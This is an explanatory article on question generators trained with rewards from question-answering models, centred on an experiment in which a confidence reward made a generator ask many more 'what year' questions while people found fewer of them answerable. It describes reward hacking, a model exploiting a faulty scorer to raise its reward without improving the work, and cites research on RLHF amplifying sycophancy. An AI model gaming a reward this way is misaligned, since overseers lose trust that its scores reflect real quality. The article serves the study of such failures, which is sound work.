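# How question-answering models used as rewards learn shortcuts, such as favouring questions about dates

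## Using a question-answering model to score generated questions

Question generation is the task of having a computer write questions about a text. One way to improve a question generator is to give its questions to a question-answering (QA) model, which takes a text and a question and returns an answer. The QA model's accuracy or confidence on each question becomes a score, called a QA-based reward, and the generator is trained to raise it. This costs far less than paying human judges, but the score may depend on a simple feature of the question, such as whether it asks for a date. If so, the generator produces more and more questions of that type, whether or not they are any good.

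Generated questions can serve as tests on course material, as prompts and clarifying questions in dialogue systems, and as training data for QA models (Xie, Pan and colleagues, *Exploring Question-Specific Rewards for Generating Deep Questions*, 2020). In *Addressing Semantic Drift in Question Generation for Semi-Supervised Question Answering* (2019), Zhang and Bansal added generated questions to a standard training set, and the share of test questions that their QA model answered exactly right rose from 71.92% to 73.61%.

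For any of these uses, a question has to be readable and about the text. Usually it also has to be answerable, meaning that the text is enough to answer it. Answerability is for people to judge, and a QA-based reward is used as a substitute for their judgement.

### How a QA model picks an answer

A one-sentence passage will do as an example:

> The physicist Marie Curie moved to Paris in 1891.

The sentence "Marie Curie moved to Paris in 1891" contains a person, a place and a year, and a question generator could ask about any of them: "Who moved to Paris in 1891?", "Where did Marie Curie move in 1891?" or "In what year did Marie Curie move to Paris?"

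The QA models in the early work on these rewards do extractive QA, in which the answer is a span of consecutive words copied from the text. Much of their training data comes from the SQuAD dataset (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016). To build it, paid workers read Wikipedia paragraphs, wrote up to five questions on each and highlighted the answers, producing 107,785 question-answer pairs.

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, describe the usual design. Their model computes two scores for every word of the passage, one for being the first word of the answer and one for being the last. A softmax, a formula that turns any list of scores into positive numbers adding up to 1, converts each list into probabilities. The model then returns the span with the best combination of start and end, provided that the end does not come before the start. For "Who moved to Paris?" the probabilities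 might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Word | Probability of starting the answer | Probability of ending the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| physicist | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Marie | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Curie | 0.03 | 0.90 |
| Paris | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 1891 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| moved, to, in (together) | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The best span is "The physicist Marie Curie", at 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.45. The shorter "Marie Curie" comes second, at 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36.

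A model of this design always selects a span, whatever the question, because its probabilities must add up to 1 over the words of the passage. Devlin and colleagues added a "no answer" option for SQuAD 2.0, a later version of the dataset that includes unanswerable questions. An extra position at the front of the input represents this option, and the model returns a span only if the span's score exceeds that position's score by a set margin. A QA model trained only on answerable questions has not learned to use this option.

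These models soon did very well on the original SQuAD. SpanBERT, a variant of BERT by Joshi, Chen and colleagues (2019), scored 94.6 on the dataset's main measure, against 91.2 for people. Scores like this help explain why researchers thought a model that could answer questions could also judge them.

### Why copying human questions was not enough

The generators in this work write one word at a time. In ordinary training, the generator receives a passage and a question that a person wrote about it. At each position, training raises the probability of the person's next word, given the passage and the person's earlier words rather than the generator's own. Researchers call this teacher forcing.

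In use, though, the generator has to continue from its own words. If it opens with an odd phrase, its training hasn't covered what to do next, and one error leads to another. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, called this mismatch between training and use exposure bias. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Machine Comprehension by Text-to-Text Neural Question Generation*, argued that the model can't learn from its mistakes under teacher forcing because it never makes any.

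There are also too few human questions to compare against. SQuAD's training set has one for each pair of passage and answer, though many others would do. Zhang and Bansal give the example of a passage about *Common Sense*, a student newspaper that first appeared in 1987, when some students thought that another paper, the *Observer*, had begun to show a conservative bias. The human question asks in what year *Common Sense* began publication. A generated question that asks when the *Observer* began to show its bias has the same answer, but it scores only 15 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of how many short word sequences a text shares with a reference text. A near copy of the human question scores 56. A QA model gave the right answer a probability of 77% for the new question and 94% for the near copy, a much smaller gap. A QA-based reward can therefore give credit for good questions that no annotator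 wrote, which word-for-word comparison cannot.

### Training on a score

To learn from such a score, the generator has to write questions of its own and adjust to the results, which makes the task one of reinforcement learning. The standard method is policy gradient. The generator samples a question and receives a single number, the reward. The update then makes that question more likely if the reward exceeds a reference level, and less likely if it falls short. The reference level is the reward baseline. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, write the gradient of the training loss for one sampled output as

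$$\nabla_\theta L \approx -\,(r(q) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(q)$$

Here q is the sampled question, r(q) is its reward, b is the baseline, θ is the generator's weights, and p is the probability the generator gives to the question. Training moves the weights against this gradient, which makes the question more likely if r(q) is above b and less likely if it is below. A larger difference between r(q) and b gives a larger update.

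The baseline b does not change the average update, as long as it does not depend on the sampled question. The probabilities of all possible questions add up to 1, so the baseline's contribution averages to zero. A good baseline reduces the noise in the updates. If every reward were positive and b were zero, each update would push up the probability of the sampled question, even if it was a bad one, and the better questions would gain on the others only over many samples.

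Researchers have set the baseline in different ways. Yuan and colleagues used a running average of past rewards. Rennie and colleagues used the reward of the output the model produces by always choosing its most probable next word, so a sampled output has to score higher than that output to be reinforced. Xie and colleagues used a constant set by hand.

Policy gradient works badly when the generator starts untrained. Ranzato and colleagues point out that with a vocabulary of about 10,000 words and sentences of 10 to 30 words, there are at least 10 to the power of 40 possible outputs, so random sampling will hardly ever produce a sensible one. Generators therefore learn from human questions first and from the reward afterwards, and most training recipes keep some training on human questions during the reward stage. Zhang and Bansal found that training with the reward alone made the questions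 hard to read.

The reward affects the update only through its size, so the update reinforces a question that scores well because of some quirk in the QA model as strongly as one that scores equally well because it is clear.

### Two families of QA-based reward

The first family, answer-match rewards, needs a target answer fixed in advance. The generator is usually answer-aware, meaning it receives the target along with the passage and must write a question that the target answers. The QA model then answers the question, and the reward is high when it returns the target. Answer-match rewards come in two versions.

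One version, which Yuan and colleagues used in 2017, measures word overlap between the predicted answer and the target with the F1 score from SQuAD. F1 ignores word order, punctuation and articles. It is the harmonic mean of the share of predicted words that are in the target and the share of target words that are in the prediction. Suppose the target for "Who moved to Paris?" is "Marie Curie", and the QA model in the table returns "The physicist Marie Curie". Without the article, the prediction has three words. Two of them are in the target, and both target words are in the prediction, so F1 is 2 × (2/3 × 1) / (2/3 + 1) = 0.8.

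The other version is the probability that the QA model gives to the target, here 0.36 if one multiplies the start and end probabilities. Zhang and Bansal preferred it because it changes more smoothly than a measure of accuracy. With F1, a slightly better question often gets the same score because the QA model returns the same words.

The second family does without a target. A confidence reward is high when the QA model concentrates its probability on one span, whether or not that span is right. Xie and colleagues, whose generator receives only the document and no answer, reasoned that if a question is answerable, the QA model should be quite sure where the answer starts and ends. They took the best allowed pair of start and end probabilities, formed their geometric mean, and stretched the result with a logarithm:

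$$R = -\log\left(1 - \sqrt{P_{\text{start}} \cdot P_{\text{end}}}\right)$$

A tiny constant, left out here, keeps the logarithm defined when the confidence reaches 1. For "Who moved to Paris?" the geometric mean is √(0.50 × 0.90), or about 0.67, and the reward is about 1.11. Xie and colleagues set their baseline at log 2, about 0.69, which is the reward for a confidence of one half. The question's reward is above this baseline, so training would make the question more likely. The calculation doesn't use the target, "Marie Curie", so the reward would have been the same if the model had been equally sure of "Paris".

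Researchers do not always distinguish the two families of reward. Xie and colleagues use "answerability reward" for both their own confidence reward and earlier rewards that depend on a target answer, including Zhang and Bansal's. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforced Question Rewriting for Conversational Question Answering*, distinguish them as supervised and unsupervised. They trained a model to rewrite questions from a conversation so that each makes sense on its own, and noticed that a small change in wording often leaves the F1 reward unchanged but shifts the confidence. Confidence is therefore a finer training signal, but a generator can probably also increase its reward through wording alone.

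The same division exists in current work on language models, which usually rewards answers instead of questions. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) contrasts two kinds of reward. The first compares a model's response with a known correct answer, sometimes using probabilities. The second, which is newer, needs no correct answer and relies on majority votes among responses or on how concentrated the model's probabilities are.

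### Shortcuts, and a score that rises while questions get worse

A reward based on a QA model's confidence is only as good as the reasons for that confidence, which may have little to do with understanding the text. A shortcut, also called a spurious correlation, is a feature that predicts the right output in the training data but is not what the task is about. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) instead describes shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions.

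*Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple QA example. A question asks when a magazine first came out, and the answer is September 1876. To find it properly, a reader has to connect "come out" with "begun" and work out that three different phrases in the passage refer to the same magazine. But a model can skip both steps, because the question starts with "when" and September 1876 is the only time expression in the passage.

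Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, call this type matching. They say it works only when the question reveals its answer type, such as a date, a person or a place, and the passage contains just one span of that type.

The passage about Curie contains one date, 1891. Suppose the generator produces the question "In what year did Marie Curie discover radium?" The answer, 1898, is not in the passage, so a person would mark the question unanswerable. A QA model that relies on type matching will still select "1891". If it gives that word a start probability of 0.95 and an end probability of 0.98 (again invented numbers), the confidence reward is about 3.35, three times what the good question "Who moved to Paris?" received. An answer-match reward would give the radium question zero if the target were "Marie Curie" but full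 marks if it were "1891", so a fixed target gives only partial protection.

This weakness hardly shows on an ordinary test. People wrote the test questions with an answer in front of them, so when a passage has only one date, a question about a date nearly always has that date as its answer. This isn't guaranteed for a generator's questions, so a QA model's high test score is weak evidence of how well it can judge them.

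Hosking and Riedel (2019), in *Evaluating Rewards for Question Generation Models*, trained generators on several rewards, including QA F1. According to *Ask to Learn* (2019), they found that the rewards agreed poorly with human judgement and that the models seemed to learn to exploit the weaknesses of whatever supplied the reward. Other groups have reported better questions from similar rewards, so such rewards do not always fail. Xie and colleagues documented the failure most fully. Training on the confidence reward raised the reward, but human raters found fewer of the questions answerable, and the share that asked "what year" rose from 11.2% to 45.0%.

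## The experiment in which a generator learned to ask "what year"

Xie and colleagues tested whether training on rewards improves questions by human standards or only raises the reward scores. They trained a generator on three different rewards, separately and in combination, and had people rate the questions without knowing which version had written them. The relevance reward seems to have helped, unlike the confidence reward.

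### The data and the generator

The experiment used HotpotQA, a dataset for which Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HOTPOTQA*, showed crowd workers two Wikipedia paragraphs and asked for a question that needs information from both. To find out when the singer of Radiohead was born, for example, a reader must first learn that the singer is Thom Yorke and then find his date of birth. Other questions compare two things, such as the number of NBA teams Michael Jordan and Kobe Bryant each played for, and some of these have a yes or no answer. Most SQuAD questions, by contrast, need only one sentence of the text.

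The generator saw only selected sentences from each paragraph. Xie and colleagues took their data split from *Semantic Graphs for Generating Deep Questions* (2020), whose generator needed short inputs. That paper kept only the sentences with the evidence for the answer and those that overlap with the human question. This left 90,440 examples for training and 6,072 for testing, and Xie and colleagues set aside another 6,072 of the training examples for tuning. The shorter passages may matter for the result, because two or three sentences usually contain few years, so a QA model answering a "what year" question has few spans of the right type to choose from.

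The generator was a small recurrent network, with one layer to read the document and one to write the question. It could copy words from the document, and another mechanism discouraged it from going over the same words twice. Its input did not include a target answer, so it could ask about any topic, including years.

### Three rewards

The fluency reward comes from a language model, a model that predicts each word of a text from the words before it. Xie and colleagues adapted BERT for this purpose and defined the reward as

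$$R_{\text{flu}} = -\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t \mid y_{<t})\right)$$

Here T is the number of words in the question, and P is the probability of each word given the earlier ones. The exponential is the question's perplexity, which is low when the words are easy to predict. With a reward baseline of −10, training reinforced questions whose perplexity was below 10.

The relevance reward comes from a classifier, also built on BERT, that estimates the probability that a question belongs to a document. Its training data included human questions as positive examples and three negative examples for each: a question about a different document, the human question with a name replaced by one from outside the document, and the human question with a name replaced by another from the same document. The last kind of replacement often produces a logical error, such as "William Shakespeare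 is written by the book". The classifier reached an F1 of 91.16 at telling positive examples from negative ones.

For the confidence reward, Xie and colleagues trained the large version of SpanBERT on HotpotQA. On held-out questions, it gave exactly the right answer 70.60% of the time and reached an F1 of 83.44. This reward is −log(1 − c), where c is the model's confidence. The relevance reward uses the same formula, with the classifier's probability in place of c.

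Xie and colleagues used a logarithm in the reward because most of the questions a generator samples are poor, and they wanted the few that beat the reward baseline to count for more. Against a baseline of 0.69, a confidence of 0.9 gives a reward of 2.30 and a confidence of 0.99 gives 4.61. The formula therefore gives the largest rewards when confidence is close to 1, regardless of why it is high.

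The generator continued to train on copying human questions during the reward stage, as in most such recipes. The share of year questions still quadrupled under the confidence reward.

### Automatic scores mostly improved

Xie and colleagues compared each trained generator with the starting generator, which had learned only from human questions. BLEU-4, METEOR and ROUGE-L measure how much a generated question overlaps with the human one. The last three columns give the change in each reward.

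| Reward used in training | BLEU-4 | METEOR | ROUGE-L | Fluency reward | Relevance reward | Confidence reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting generator) | 13.46 | 21.39 | 35.06 | – | – | – |
| Fluency | 15.22 | 19.49 | 35.08 | +1.48 | +0.49 | +0.03 |
| Relevance | 14.83 | 20.63 | 35.58 | +1.06 | +0.61 | +0.04 |
| Confidence | 13.95 | 18.73 | 34.07 | +1.30 | +0.18 | +0.21 |
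| All three | 15.41 | 19.61 | 35.12 | +1.57 | +0.61 | +0.49 |

Training on the confidence reward raised that reward by 0.21, which would take a question from a confidence of 0.5 to about 0.6. BLEU-4 rose by about half a point, and the relevance reward also rose, though it was not used in this training. These three increases were statistically significant. The fluency reward rose too, but not significantly.

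METEOR and ROUGE-L fell, but this does not necessarily mean the questions got worse, because METEOR also fell under every other reward, including the one people preferred. Length probably explains much of the fall. The starting generator wrote questions 1.44 times as long as the human ones, and reward training brought the ratio down to between 1.13 and 1.25. BLEU penalises surplus words, and Xie and colleagues attribute its large improvements to the shorter questions. METEOR and ROUGE-L give more credit for covering the words of the human question, which a long question does more easily. *Semantic Graphs for Generating Deep Questions* reports that an older system, CGC-QG, had the best METEOR and ROUGE-L scores of the systems compared there and the worst BLEU-1. Its questions averaged 33.7 words, against 17.7 for human questions, and many were unanswerable or had errors in meaning.

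When each of the three rewards was used alone, confidence scored lowest on BLEU-4, METEOR and ROUGE-L, which was a slight sign of trouble. The generator trained on all three rewards showed no such sign. By the field's usual standards it was a success, with a BLEU-4 of 15.41 against 15.53 for the best earlier system in the comparison, which had also received the answer and extra linguistic information.

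Word overlap can score a bad question higher than a good one. Xie and colleagues gave two examples in the slides for a talk on the work. A garbled question, in which the poet Lawrence Ferlinghetti "is a short story written by who", scores 0.54, while a good rewording of a question about which of two mines operated earlier scores 0.00.

### What people thought of the questions

For the human evaluation, Xie and colleagues drew 200 test documents at random and collected questions about them from five generators. Three of six workers rated each question by filling in a questionnaire, from which the researchers calculated the ratings. The workers first marked whether the question was readable. An unreadable question got the lowest fluency rating and no other ratings. For readable questions, the number of grammatical errors determined the fluency rating, and answerability was rated yes or no.

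| Reward used in training | Fluency (1–5) | Relevance (1–3) | Answerability (0–1) | Complexity (1–3) | Unreadable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting generator) | 3.98 | 2.77 | 0.67 | 1.59 | 11.8% |
| Fluency | 4.07 | 2.78 | 0.61 | 1.50 | 10.7% |
| Relevance | 4.24 | 2.83 | 0.70 | 1.51 | 4.4% |
| Confidence | 3.82 | 2.63 | 0.46 | 1.55 | 11.0% |
| All three | 4.10 | 2.72 | 0.53 | 1.52 | 10.0% |

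The confidence reward lowered every rating, including answerability, the quality it was supposed to improve, which fell from 0.67 to 0.46. These averages leave out unreadable questions. Among all questions, the share that were both readable and answerable fell from about 59% to about 41%.

Xie and colleagues give no significance tests for the human ratings. For answerability, treating each readable question as a single yes-or-no judgement gives a standard error of roughly 0.05 for the difference between two generators. The fall of 0.21 is about four times that, so it is very unlikely to be chance. The fall of 0.14 with all three rewards is also probably real. The gain of 0.03 from the relevance reward is smaller than the standard error, so it is only weak evidence that this reward makes questions more answerable.

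The relevance reward's other main benefit was better fluency, which came almost entirely from fewer unreadable questions, each of which scores 1. Without those questions, average fluency was about 4.38 for the starting generator and 4.39 after relevance training. The confidence reward left the number of unreadable questions about the same, but the average for the readable ones dropped to about 4.17, so these had more grammatical errors than before.

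The fall in relevance from 2.77 to 2.63 is harder to interpret because Xie and colleagues calculated relevance partly from the questionnaire item on answerability. Some of it may therefore be the fall in answerability counted again.

The human ratings don't show that questions get worse the more training raises a faulty reward. Training on all three rewards raised the confidence reward by 0.49, more than twice as much as training on confidence alone, yet people found its questions no less answerable (0.53 against 0.46). Xie and colleagues took the larger increase as a sign that the rewards help each other. Alternatively, a generator may be able to raise the QA model's confidence in several ways, some less harmful than others, and the other two rewards may have steered it away from the worst. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, adding the relevance and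 fluency rewards did not bring answerability back to its starting level.

None of the ratings measures variety. People judged each question separately, so a generator that asked one sensible year question about every document could have scored very well but been of little use for writing a test or producing training data. Ren, Wang and Rafferty (2025) say in *Enhancing Question Generation through Diversity-Seeking Reinforcement Learning with Bilevel Policy Decomposition* that most earlier reinforcement learning for question generation also neglected variety, because it was designed to find only the highest-scoring question.

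### Why one reward worked better than the other

Xie and colleagues then compared the rewards directly with the human ratings. The median relevance reward rose with the human relevance rating, and the relevance reward also correlated strongly with the fluency and answerability ratings. The median confidence reward was low whether or not people found the questions answerable. The fluency reward rose only slightly with the human fluency rating.

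They concluded that a reward tends to improve questions if it agrees with human judgement, and they recommend checking this agreement before training on a reward. This is sensible advice, but the evidence comes from only three rewards in one experiment. They also do not specify whether the comparison pooled questions from all five generators. If it did, some of the questions were written after training on the confidence reward, and that training may be partly responsible for the poor agreement. A check on the starting generator's questions could then have shown better agreement.

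Much of the difference in agreement probably comes from how the two models were trained, though Xie and colleagues did not test this. The relevance classifier was trained on three spoiled questions for every good one, and the spoiled questions contained mistakes that generators make. These included "ghost entities", names that do not occur in the document. *Semantic Graphs for Generating Deep Questions* lists them as one of the main types of error in a manual check of earlier HotpotQA generators. The QA model was trained only on questions that people wrote to be answerable.

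### Questions with high and low scores

To see what the rewards favoured, Xie and colleagues picked out high- and low-scoring questions from the generator trained on all three rewards. Most of the printed examples with a high confidence reward were "what year" questions. The rise in year questions to 45.0%, however, comes from a different generator, trained on the confidence reward alone.

One high-scoring example is "The Worst Journey in The Worst Journey was born in what year?" The printed passage is about *The Worst Journey in the World*, a book that Apsley Cherry-Garrard wrote and published in 1922. The question garbles the title and asks when the book was born. The passage gives no birth year, but it contains exactly one year, 1922, which a QA model that relies on type matching would choose with great confidence.

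In the other, less absurd example, the passage describes Weber's Store in Sanders County, Montana. The county was founded in 1905, and the store was added to the National Register of Historic Places in 1986. The question asks when the county was founded, but it calls the shop "Terry's Store", a name that is not in the passage. Strictly, the question is unanswerable, although a reader who assumes the name is a mistake would answer 1905. A QA model could not choose between the two years just by looking for a year, but it could by matching the word "founded", which is right next to 1905 in the passage. Xie and colleagues do not report which answers the QA model chose, so these accounts of its behaviour are plausible guesses.

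Both low-scoring examples are sound questions. One asks which organisation publishes the magazine John Stoltenberg used to edit. The other asks in which country 8 Spruce Street, a New York skyscraper, and the original World Trade Center are located. According to Xie and colleagues, the QA model gives low scores to questions that require reasoning, such as making a comparison, or world knowledge, such as knowing that the United States is a country.

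That fits the skyscraper question well, but the magazine question has another possible explanation. The publisher is AARP, which the passage names in full and also abbreviates several times. A QA model could interpret the question correctly and still divide its probability between these correct spans. If it split the probability evenly between two spans, its confidence would be one half, and the reward would only just reach the baseline. A confidence reward therefore penalises a question whose answer appears in several places, even though this is not a flaw in the question. A year that occurs only once in the passage avoids this penalty.

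Year questions also appear in the examples for the other two rewards. "Eleven: A Music Company was born in what year?" received a high fluency reward, although "born" is the wrong verb for a company. The relevance classifier gave a high score to a question about the birth year of the singer of "Sk8er Boi", although the passage gives the year of an album but not her birth year. Seven of the twelve printed questions ask for a year, some with high rewards and some with low ones. This suggests that the generator trained on all three rewards asked many year questions, and that the other two rewards did little to discourage them. Xie and colleagues selected the examples, however, so they can't be used to estimate how common year questions were.

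### What remains conjecture

Xie and colleagues measured both the increase in year questions and the fall in human ratings. The 45.0% figure comes from the generator trained on the confidence reward alone, so the other rewards cannot have caused it. But Xie and colleagues report only one generator for each setting, so it is unclear how much this figure would vary if they repeated the training.

Xie and colleagues suggest that bias in the training data may be responsible. They argue that many HotpotQA questions ask about dates or times, so the QA model has learned a spurious correlation between asking for a year and being answerable. They do not say how many of the training questions ask for a year, and Yang and colleagues found that dates were the answer to only 9% of a sample of 100 questions. Xie and colleagues also did not test the QA model for the correlation. They could have tested it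 directly by taking the starting generator's questions and comparing the average confidence reward for year questions with that for all others, separately for answerable and unanswerable questions.

They also don't report the share of year questions for the generators trained on the other rewards. The fluency reward could well have increased it too, because "was born in what year" is a short stock phrase with predictable words. If the share also rose a lot under that reward, the QA model would only partly explain why the generator learned to ask "what year".

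It is also unknown whether the year questions were the bad ones, because Xie and colleagues do not break the answerability ratings down by type of question. If the 55% of questions that did not ask for a year remained as answerable as the starting generator's questions, at 0.67, then only about one year question in five could have been answerable, given the overall figure of 0.46. In that case, removing the surplus year questions would repair most of the harm. If more of the year questions were answerable, then the other questions must have got worse as well, and removing the surplus would not repair most of it.

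### Would a better QA model have helped?

Xie and colleagues blame the QA model, which they call "immature". They think it could not distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones, particularly when the answer required reasoning. They expect the reward to become more useful as QA models improve, which they say will require better reasoning and less bias.

These two improvements would fix different errors. Better reasoning should raise the reward for sound but difficult questions, like the one about the skyscraper. It would not necessarily lower the reward for asking what year a book was born, so a QA model could score much higher on HotpotQA and still reward bad questions about years. SQuAD's easier questions offer a partial check. On that dataset, Zhu and Hauff (2021) found in *Evaluating BERT-based Rewards for Question Generation with Reinforcement Learning* that a reward based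 on the same confidence measure left human-rated answerability almost unchanged, at 0.66 against 0.67.

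## How a difference in confidence becomes a flood of one question type

Xie and colleagues did not test how the QA model's confidence raised the share of year questions from 11.2% to 45.0%. This section infers a likely mechanism from how QA models learn and how rewards act on a generator, and many of its numbers are worked examples. In this account, the QA model's confidence shows how clearly one span stands out, not whether the text answers the question. A year often stands out because the passage has no other year, and training then multiplies the advantage this gives to year questions.

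### What a QA model learns when every question has an answer

In HotpotQA and the original SQuAD, every question has an answer. Training raises the probability of the right span, so the best a QA model can do is to give each span the probability that it is the answer, assuming there is one. For a question of unknown quality, the chance that a span is right has two factors:

$$P(\text{right}) = P(\text{answerable}) \times P(\text{right} \mid \text{answerable})$$

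Every training question is answerable, so the model learns only P(right | answerable). The data contain no information about when P(answerable) is below 1.

Consider again the question "In what year did Marie Curie discover radium?" and a passage that mentions only one year, 1891. If the passage did answer the question, the answer would have to be 1891. A confidence near 1 is therefore a good estimate of P(right | answerable), but it is wrong to use it as an estimate of P(answerable), which is 0 here.

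This changes the explanation that Xie and colleagues proposed, in which the QA model had learned that questions about years are more likely to be answerable. HotpotQA could not literally have taught it this, because all of the dataset's questions are answerable. The date questions in the training data may still have made the model more confident when it chooses between dates. But a question type can get high confidence without being common in training. It may be enough that passages rarely contain two spans of the type the question asks for.

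In *Simple and Effective Multi-Paragraph Reading Comprehension*, Clark and Gardner (2017) trained a QA model on SQuAD paragraphs that all contained the answer, then ran it on several paragraphs from the same article, some without the answer, and kept the most confident result. Asked when the Scottish Parliament holds its Members' Debate, the model was more confident in "1 March 1979", the date of a referendum, than in the correct "Immediately after Decision Time". Asked who Warsz was, it gave a higher score to Maria Skłodowska-Curie, from a paragraph about people born in Warsaw, than to the correct "nobleman". Its accuracy began to fall when it was given more than two paragraphs. Clark and Gardner hypothesized that the model had become too confident in patterns that work only when an answer exists.

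They measured confidence by the raw scores of the spans, whereas Xie and colleagues used probabilities, which contain even less information about answerability. The softmax that produces the probabilities depends only on the differences between scores, so two spans that score 9 and 6 get the same probabilities as if they scored 2 and −1. Even if the raw scores contained some information about whether any span fits the question well, the confidence reward would lose it.

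A QA model can be highly confident when the question makes no sense. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018) reports that one can often cut a model's input to one or two words while its prediction stays the same and its confidence stays about as high. People do much worse on the shortened inputs. In an example from *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering* (2020), shortening the question to "news" left a QA model's correct answer unchanged and lowered its confidence only from 0.57 to 0.51. A generator trained on such a model's confidence may therefore lose little reward when its questions are garbled, which would fit the extra grammatical errors that raters found.

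### Counting the candidates

A candidate is a span of the type that the question asks for. Suppose the QA model gives k candidates equal probability and everything else zero. Each candidate then has a start probability and an end probability of 1/k, and the confidence is also 1/k. The reward, −ln(1 − c) for a confidence of c, becomes ln(k/(k − 1)). This is infinite for a single candidate, but a real model always gives some probability to other spans, so the table uses a confidence of 0.95 for that case. The last column shows the results for a plain reward of c with a baseline of 0.5.

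| Candidates | Confidence | Reward | Reward minus baseline (ln 2) | Confidence minus 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.95 | 3.00 | +2.30 | +0.45 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.41 | −0.29 | −0.17 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.22 | −0.47 | −0.30 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.11 | −0.59 | −0.40 |

If a passage mentions one year and two people, a question about the year scores 2.30 above the baseline, and a question about a person scores no higher than the baseline. With three people, the question about a person scores below the baseline, so training makes the model less likely to ask it.

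The logarithm makes the reward rise faster as the model nears certainty. Each time the model's remaining doubt halves, the reward rises by another 0.69, whether confidence goes from 0.50 to 0.75 or from 0.95 to 0.975. A small increase in confidence therefore adds ten times as much reward at 0.95 as at 0.50. A question's reward can never fall more than 0.69 below the baseline, however unsure the model is, so a question type can score below the baseline in most passages and still average above it. If a type has one candidate in some passages and three in the rest, its average reward matches the baseline when about one passage in nine has a single candidate. With the plain reward, more than one passage in four would need to have a single candidate.

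Later work on language models recommends nearly the opposite shape for the reward. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) finds that a reward should have an upper limit and should rise quickly at first, then level off. Lowering the limit made it harder for the model to raise its reward without improving its answers.

Counting candidates assumes the worst case, in which the QA model goes by answer type alone. The more the model uses the rest of the question, the more this calculation exaggerates the problem. In "Who moved to Paris in 1891?", for example, the wording can favour one person over another, and the confidence will then be well above 1/k. The calculation applies to any answer type, so a percentage or a nationality that occurs only once in a passage would earn the same bonus as a year that does.

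### From a reward gap to a share of the output

How far a given advantage shifts the output depends on what holds the generator back. In a common method, training maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

$$\sum_q p(q)\,r(q) \;-\; \beta \sum_q p(q)\,\ln\frac{p(q)}{p_0(q)}$$

Here p₀ is the starting generator, p is the trained one, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. To find the best p, one sets the derivative with respect to each p(q) to zero, with a multiplier λ to make the probabilities add up to 1:

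$$r(q) - \beta\left(\ln\frac{p(q)}{p_0(q)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for p(q), as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) does in this way, gives

$$p(q) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_0(q)\,e^{r(q)/\beta}$$

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies each question's probability by exp(r/β) and then rescales. The reward baseline has no effect on this result, because subtracting the same number from every reward changes only Z.

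For the confidence reward, the multiplier at confidence c is 1/(1 − c) raised to the power 1/β. With β = 1, it is 1.5 for a confidence of one third, 2 for 0.5, 20 for 0.95 and 100 for 0.99.

We can simplify by giving all year questions one reward and all other questions another. Training then multiplies the odds of a year question by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between the two rewards. When the share of year questions rose from 11.2% to 45.0%, their odds rose from 0.126 (0.112/0.888) to 0.818, a factor of about 6.5. The natural logarithm of that factor is 1.87, so the change requires a reward gap of 1.87β. With a weak penalty of β = 0.1, the share can therefore quadruple with a gap of only 0.19, which is the difference between a confidence of 0.50 and one of about 0.59.

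The experiment allows a rough estimate of the actual gap. Training on the confidence reward alone raised that reward's average by 0.21, while the share of year questions rose by 33.8 percentage points. If the shift towards year questions caused the whole increase, they must have scored about 0.62 more than other questions on average (0.21/0.338). That is the difference between a confidence of 0.50 and one of about 0.73, far less than the gap of 2.30 in the table. The estimate could be too high or too low, because rewards within each group probably changed too.

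The penalty also applies to each passage separately, so the share should rise most where a passage has only one year. If half the passages stayed at 11.2%, the other half would have to reach 78.8%, which requires a gap of about 3.4β.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the general result for any trait that an output either has or lacks. They study sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to agree with a user's false belief, in models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward in RLHF comes from a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of outputs. Their formula contains the factor p(1 − p), where p is the trait's starting share, so training hardly amplifies a trait that the starting model almost never shows. A question type that began at 0.1% would reach only about 0.6% if its odds rose by a factor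 of 6.5. This may partly explain why years took over rather than a rarer answer type that also tends to occur once per passage.

Shapira and colleagues also point out that the result depends on each group's average of exp(r/β), not its average reward. A few outputs with extreme rewards can dominate the average of exp(r/β), and the logarithm in the confidence reward produces such rewards.

The researchers tested the mechanism on prompts in which the user holds a false belief. For roughly 30–40% of the prompts, public reward models gave higher average scores to responses that agreed with the user than to responses that corrected the mistake. As the researchers sampled more responses to each prompt and kept only the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the reward gap measured beforehand had predicted. Nobody has published the same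 measurement for the year questions.

### The loss in the experiment was different

Xie and colleagues used a mixed loss instead of this penalty. The part for copying human questions pulls the generator towards those questions and not towards its own starting point. For a pull of this kind, *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a different optimum:

$$p(q) = \frac{\beta\,p_{\text{ref}}(q)}{\lambda - r(q)}$$

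Here p_ref is the distribution of the human questions, β is the weight of the copying loss relative to the reward, and λ again makes the probabilities add up to 1. This formula has no exponential, but a higher reward still means a higher probability.

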